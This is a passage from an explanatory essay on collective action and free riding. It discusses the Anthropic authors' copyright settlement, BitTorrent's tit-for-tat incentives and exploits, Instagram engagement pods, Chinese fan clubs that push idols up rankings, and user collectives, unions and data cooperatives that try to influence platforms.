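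Somebody still had to start the case, and the lawyers acted as entrepreneurs, working without pay in the hope of a share of the proceeds. They first asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million. The judge awarded them $101.6 million, 3.75 times the value of their hours at their usual rates. The three class representatives sat for depositions, travelled to hearings and helped to negotiate the settlement. They each asked for an extra $50,000 for this work and got $15,000, a selective incentive that no other class member received.

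By mid-April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works. Only 350 valid opt-outs arrived on time, covering 1,802 works, or less than 0.4% of the total. By then a claim required little more than paperwork and was expected to pay about $3,000, so these figures do not measure willingness to contribute to a common cause. Including owners by default mattered more at the start, when any payment was uncertain and many owners had probably never heard of the case. If owners had needed to sign up then, the class would probably have been much smaller.

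It also mattered for the roughly 40,000 works that nobody had claimed or withdrawn by mid-April, because the settlement ends their owners' claims even if they never collect any money. The administrator sent notices to 594,945 possible members, using contact details from sources that included the Authors Guild and more than 170 publishers, so the class could build on groups that had organised for other purposes. When an entertainment lawyer tried to opt out more than four months after the deadline, the judge refused because he had received notice. She allowed two other late requests, one from an author who had suffered a stroke.

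Default membership helps only people covered by the class definition. To qualify, a book needed a standard identification number and a timely copyright registration, so many authors whose work was in the same pirate libraries got no money. They still share one benefit with class members, because Anthropic must destroy the pirated files unless the law requires it to keep them.

The settlement also gives authors no new power to withhold their work. Some objectors asked for licensing schemes, the deletion of AI models or an end to training on scanned books, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that these requests went beyond the settlement. Class members can still bring a new case over what Anthropic's models produce, or over anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

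## How user collectives recruit and keep members

A class action can include people who have never heard of it, but most online groups have to get each member to do something, often every day. Many members could enjoy the result without contributing. The table compares how four kinds of group deal with this problem.

| Group | What a contributor gets | Who can see a defection | Who bears the cost of enforcement |
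|---|---|---|---|
| BitTorrent users downloading the same file | Faster downloads | The computers that exchange data with hers | Almost nobody, because the software does it |
| Instagram "pods", whose members like one another's posts | Likes and comments on her own posts | The member whose post she skipped | Administrators and members who check |
| Fan clubs that push a pop star up online rankings | Priority for concert tickets, and standing among fans | The club, if it keeps track | Unpaid organisers |
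| Users who promote content they think a platform suppresses | The satisfaction of helping | Usually nobody | Nobody, because there is no enforcement |

### File sharing

Gnutella, an early file-sharing network, let people download music directly from one another's computers without having to share anything in return. In *Free riding on Gnutella*, Adar and Huberman (2000) monitored its traffic for 24 hours and counted the files that 33,335 computers were offering. Two thirds offered none, and the top 1% offered 37% of all the files. Many of the files were also of little use, since 63% of a sample of 11,585 sharing computers never answered a search request. Adar and Huberman could not see who was downloading, so they could not tell how much each non-sharer took.

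Sharing files on Gnutella used up a person's bandwidth and exposed her to lawsuits. Adar and Huberman warned that record companies needed to sue only the few people who supplied most of the files, and that the network might collapse. *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) reported that the network's performance had worsened. However, the mathematical models in *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks* suggest that such networks can work well despite a lot of free riding. Copying a file does not use it up, so a few people can supply many others until their connections are full.

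Earlier systems had tried to make people share. Some electronic bulletin boards required users to upload a file before downloading one, so users uploaded bad artwork or random text. Napster, another music-sharing service, put every download in a shared folder by default, but users could move the files out. Some also pretended to have slow connections so that others wouldn't download from them.

BitTorrent rewards people for the data they send to others while they are downloading. Cohen (2003), in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, describes how each user's software decides whom to help:

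1. It divides the file into pieces, typically of a quarter of a megabyte, and tells the other computers which pieces it has.
2. It measures how fast each of them has been sending it data, averaged over about 20 seconds.
3. Every ten seconds it picks the fastest senders and uploads to them, by default to four computers at a time. It refuses to upload to the rest.
4. It gives one computer a trial regardless of how much that computer has sent, and picks a new one every 30 seconds. Newcomers can get their first pieces this way, and the software may discover a better partner.

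Cohen calls this a form of tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. The software also checks each finished piece against a published fingerprint, so users cannot pass off junk data as a contribution.

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, players had to spend tokens to punish someone. A BitTorrent user who cuts off a free rider, however, can give the upload slot to someone who sends her more data, so she gains by enforcing the rule and has no reason to leave it to others.

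If the collective good is a file that stays available to everyone, faster downloads are a selective incentive in Olson's sense, because each user gets them in addition to that good and according to what she uploads. The incentive ends when she has the whole file. Cohen observed that people often stopped uploading at that point, although other users considered it polite to continue for a while. The standard software kept uploading until someone closed the window, so some people kept contributing only because they were away from their computers.

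### Getting round tit-for-tat

BitTorrent gives people a reason to upload enough to win a place among a computer's fastest senders, but not to upload more. Suppose a computer divides 100 kilobytes a second equally among its four fastest senders, and five others send it data at 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 kilobytes a second. Ignoring trial uploads, each of the first four gets 25 and the last gets nothing. The one sending 30 could cut back to 11 and still get 25. Levin, LaCurts and colleagues argue in *BitTorrent is an Auction* that this is an auction for places rather than tit-for-tat.

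Piatek, Isdal and colleagues built a modified program called BitTyrant to exploit the gap, described in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*. It chooses partners and upload speeds to get the most data back for each unit it sends. It improved performance by a median of 70% for a user who could upload one megabit a second. Users gained from BitTyrant whether or not others used it, but if everyone used it, average performance could be worse than with the ordinary software. This is much like the farmers' problem, except that the ordinary software contributes by default and a user has to install something else to stop.

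Piatek and colleagues concluded that BitTorrent depended heavily on altruism, by which they meant uploading that brought the user no benefit. Much of it was probably unintentional, since few people know how their software allocates uploads. In *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap*, Locher, Moore and colleagues presented BitThief, a program that downloaded entire files, often quickly, without uploading any real data. The trial places that help newcomers get started also help users who never intend to contribute.

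### Instagram pods

Instagram shows a post to more people if it attracts likes and comments, so members of an engagement pod agree to like and comment on one another's posts. PetaPixel's *People are Forming Instagram ‘Pods’* (2017) describes groups of about 10 to 20 people who shared each new post in a group message. The pods often had strict rules, and were hard to join and easy to get thrown out of.

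Suppose each of 15 members posts once a day and comments on all the other posts. A comment is worth 10 cents to the person who receives it, and writing one takes 4 cents' worth of effort, so each member gains 84 cents a day. If one member stops commenting, she gains $1.40 a day until the others notice. If they expel her after one day, she has gained an extra 56 cents but loses 84 cents every day from then on.

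The threat works because members can stop commenting on one person's posts without hurting anyone else, whereas the thousand farmers cannot withhold the benefits of the tariff from one neighbour. A comment is a favour to a particular member rather than a collective good, so the pod relies more on excluding people than on offering a separate reward.

Expulsion matters less in a large pod, where fewer people notice what one member does, and an expelled member can easily join another. In *The Pod People*, Weerasinghe, Flanigan and colleagues (2020) studied 1.8 million posts that users advertised in more than 400 pods on the messaging service Telegram. According to a report on the study, Mimikama's *Instagram*, these pods had between 900 and 17,000 members, and only 4% required a minimum number of followers.

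Large pods therefore often make people contribute first. Agorapulse's *Instagram Pods*, a marketing company's blog post, lists typical rules. A member likes or comments on a set number of recent posts, usually ten or fewer, writes a code to declare this, and only then adds a link to her own post. Comments must have at least four words. Someone still has to check whether the declaration is true, and everyone in the pod benefits from the checking. The pods that Agorapulse describes also required members to follow the administrators' accounts. This gives administrators a selective incentive, which helps explain why anyone takes on the work.

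Pods seem to work. Mimikama reports that 70% of users who joined one at least doubled the number of likes and comments they received. Weerasinghe and colleagues also estimated that using a pod brought more comments on later posts from people who were probably not in it. Some users may have joined a pod while also working harder on their accounts in other ways, which would explain part of the increase.

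Pods take some of this extra attention away from people outside them, whose posts appear lower down. Instagram's owner has tried to stop the practice, and a group that has to advertise for members is easy for the platform to find. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Removes 10 Instagram Algorithm-Gaming Groups* reports that one of the removed groups had 45,364 members and that another had gained more than 4,000 in two weeks.

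### Fan clubs

Fans of Chinese and Korean pop stars, known as idols, organise to raise their idol's position in rankings and recommendations. They like and share posts, play videos repeatedly and try to make topics trend. They believe brands and television producers look at the resulting figures when choosing whom to hire. Even fans who did nothing to help can enjoy the idol's success, so the free-riding share γ is close to 1.

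In *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) followed 43 organisers from 12 Chinese fan clubs between 2021 and 2023 to find out how they get people to take part. The researchers interviewed all the organisers and 15 ordinary fans, held three group discussions and attended 22 meetings in person. Two of them also did the fans' routine tasks for one or two hours each weekday. This gave the researchers access to private discussions, but the organisers sometimes adopted their suggestions, so they influenced what they were studying. They also chose successful clubs, which makes it hard to tell which methods contributed to that success.

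The organisers estimated that about 10% of a club's followers take part in simple daily tasks, 3–5% in complicated ones and up to 20% when something important happens, such as a new album. In a club with 500,000 followers, that would be about 50,000 people on an ordinary day and up to 100,000 on a big one. One ordinary fan argued for staying out much as Olson would have, asking, "Does my small effort as a single user really make a difference?" and adding that other fans would do the work if she didn't.

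Organisers first try to convince fans that the work matters, citing idols who got contracts after their figures improved. They also make the work easier, since they agree that people are more willing to help when a task needs less attention. On the video site Bilibili, a fan using the phone app has to click every 20 minutes, but the web version can repeat a video automatically. One organiser therefore asks for plays in the morning, when fans are at work in front of a computer.

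Organisers sometimes want fewer people to take part. On Weibo, a large Chinese social network, fans try to move a comment up the page by adding long chains of replies. Organisers believe this helps only if the people replying have paid memberships and a record of frequent activity. They think replies from anyone else may look like spam and push the comment down. Organisers of small, close-knit groups therefore let only qualified members reply. Organisers with a large following tell everyone not to use the method, because they cannot control who joins in.

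Appeals to loyalty are also important. In one method, which fans call "guilt-tripping", organisers remind people how hard the idol has worked, say that he has nobody else to rely on, and describe what will happen to his career if they do nothing. A fan who feels that she would be betraying him has a reason to act even if she doubts that her clicks matter. Unlike the social pressure that Olson expected in small groups, this works without anyone watching her, because it relies on her seeing herself as a loyal fan.

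One organiser said that only a small fraction of fans refuse to respond to such appeals. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% of followers skip the daily tasks, unless most followers do not count as fans.

The clubs also use a selective incentive in Olson's sense. When they distribute benefits such as early access to concert tickets, they consider how much of this work a fan has done. But a better chance of a ticket is probably too small a reward to explain the daily work. If a ticket is worth $200 more to a fan than its price, and priority raises her chance of getting one from 10% to 60%, the priority is worth $100 to her. If she spends an hour on the tasks every weekday for a year, she earns about 38 cents an hour.

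Platforms have changed their rules in response. According to Xiao and colleagues, Weibo moved entertainment topics to a separate trending list in 2020, and Melon, a South Korean music service, stopped counting muted plays in 2023. Such changes can suddenly make a familiar task useless, and organisers then have to find a new one by trial and error.

### Promoting content for other people

Some users like or comment on posts that do not particularly interest them because they think the algorithm is hiding those posts from people who would enjoy them. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) models how this could work. The recommender system in the model finds patterns of taste in users' ratings but keeps only those above a certain strength, so people whose tastes form weaker patterns get recommendations for whatever is popular.

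For example, suppose 25 popular films have 100 fans each, and nine other people like only one documentary. Everyone gives their favourite a 5 and everything else a 0. The strength of each pattern is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, which is √(100 × 5²) = 50 for a popular film and √(9 × 5²) = 15 for the documentary. If the system drops every pattern with a strength of 20 or less, it recommends popular films to the documentary's nine fans.

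Now suppose some film fans, each with a different favourite, give the documentary a 4. Eleven are just too few, because their other ratings slightly weaken the new pattern. With 12, the pattern's strength passes 20 and the system recommends the documentary to the nine fans. It still recommends the film fans' favourites to them, which they rated 5. If they had rated the documentary above 5, the system would have recommended it to them too.

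Fedorova and colleagues prove a general guarantee. Let *m* members each give an item the rating *x*, which must be lower than every mainstream user's rating of her own favourite. The item's real fans will then get it, and no mainstream user will get a worse recommendation, if

t² < min(P², mx² + F) – x√n × A.

Here *t* is the strength at which the system drops a pattern, *P* is the strength of the weakest mainstream pattern, *F* is the sum of the real fans' squared ratings, *n* is the number of popular items, and *A* is the highest total rating the members give to any one popular item. The result applies when the item's fans like nothing else and their pattern would otherwise be too weak to keep.

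In the example, the guarantee begins at 18 members, although 12 are enough. The rule is therefore cautious, and members would need to know a lot about other people's tastes to use it. The last term shows why members should have varied favourites. If all 18 loved the same film, *A* would rise from 5 to 90 and the guarantee would no longer apply.

The nine documentary fans gain and nobody loses, but the members get nothing for themselves. Fedorova and colleagues argue that users have a reason to join an effective collective if they care even slightly about the people it helps. Such slight concern is always enough only if joining takes no effort. Suppose the better recommendation is worth $10 to each of the nine fans, and a user would want 50 cents to make up for the trouble of rating the documentary. If she knows that she would be the twelfth member, and that her rating would therefore change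 the recommendation, she has a reason to join if she values a dollar to a stranger at more than about half a cent to herself. If 12 others have already joined, she has no reason to, because the fans will get the better recommendation without her.

The platform may gain as well. With 12 members, the nine fans get something they rate 5, so total satisfaction rises by 45 points. Total ratings rise by 48, which benefits a platform that makes money from any kind of activity. Users may intend the campaign as a protest, but it puts no pressure on such a platform. Real platforms, however, do not value all activity equally. Facebook removed pods even though they produce likes and comments.

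Fedorova and colleagues also tested the idea on records from Goodreads, a website where readers list books. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, then altered the records to simulate a campaign for ten little-known authors and retrained the model. Before the campaign, the model recommended Edwidge Danticat's book to only one of the 15 test readers who had listed it. Afterwards, it recommended the book to 14 of them. For each of the ten authors, the retrained model recommended the author's book to at least 90% of the test readers who had listed it, and the model's overall accuracy hardly changed.

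However, the simulated collective included 80% of the readers who liked the most popular books. The fan clubs use organisers, tickets and appeals to guilt, yet they expect no more than 20% of their followers to take part on a big occasion. The researchers thought a smaller collective would also succeed, but did not test one.

Their May 2025 survey of 100 American users gives some idea of how many people might help. Twenty had deliberately interacted with something so that the platform would show it to others, and 20 had avoided something so that it would not. In all, 32 had done at least one. Most of those who had promoted something wanted to support a creator or source they liked or approved of. Others had avoided political posts or content they thought harmful. The question was whether they had ever done this, so the survey does not show how many would join an organised campaign or keep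 helping after the first week.

### Platform unions and data cooperatives

In *Platform Unions* (Garden, 2024), labour law professor Charlotte Garden argues that the law should help social media users form unions and bargain with platforms over how the platforms use people's data and which posts they remove or promote. A single user has no influence over these policies, but users have leverage together because the platform depends on them. A union could also employ experts to find out what the platform does and check that it keeps its promises. Users already try to influence platforms together, and Garden thinks unions could make these efforts more effective and more democratic.

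When asked whether platform unions are politically feasible, she answers "Not today". She expects a law creating them to face free speech objections under the First Amendment.

If a union of platform users won privacy rules that covered everyone, users could benefit without paying dues, as workers can in right-to-work states. The union would therefore need compulsory dues or something to offer only its members. It could, for example, help members appeal account suspensions, but many users might not expect to ever need that help.

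A worker data cooperative can recruit and keep members more easily. Its members, such as delivery drivers, own it together and pool records of their jobs, hours and pay. Drivers who shared nothing can use any findings it publishes, but if only contributors can see which areas and times pay best, a driver has a reason to share her own records. The first few members learn very little from one another, so the cooperative may need a sponsor or a useful service, such as an expense tracker, to get started. Later members gain more by joining because there are more records to compare. But if too many drivers follow the same advice to the same area, each will get fewer orders there, so the members may prefer to keep the cooperative small.
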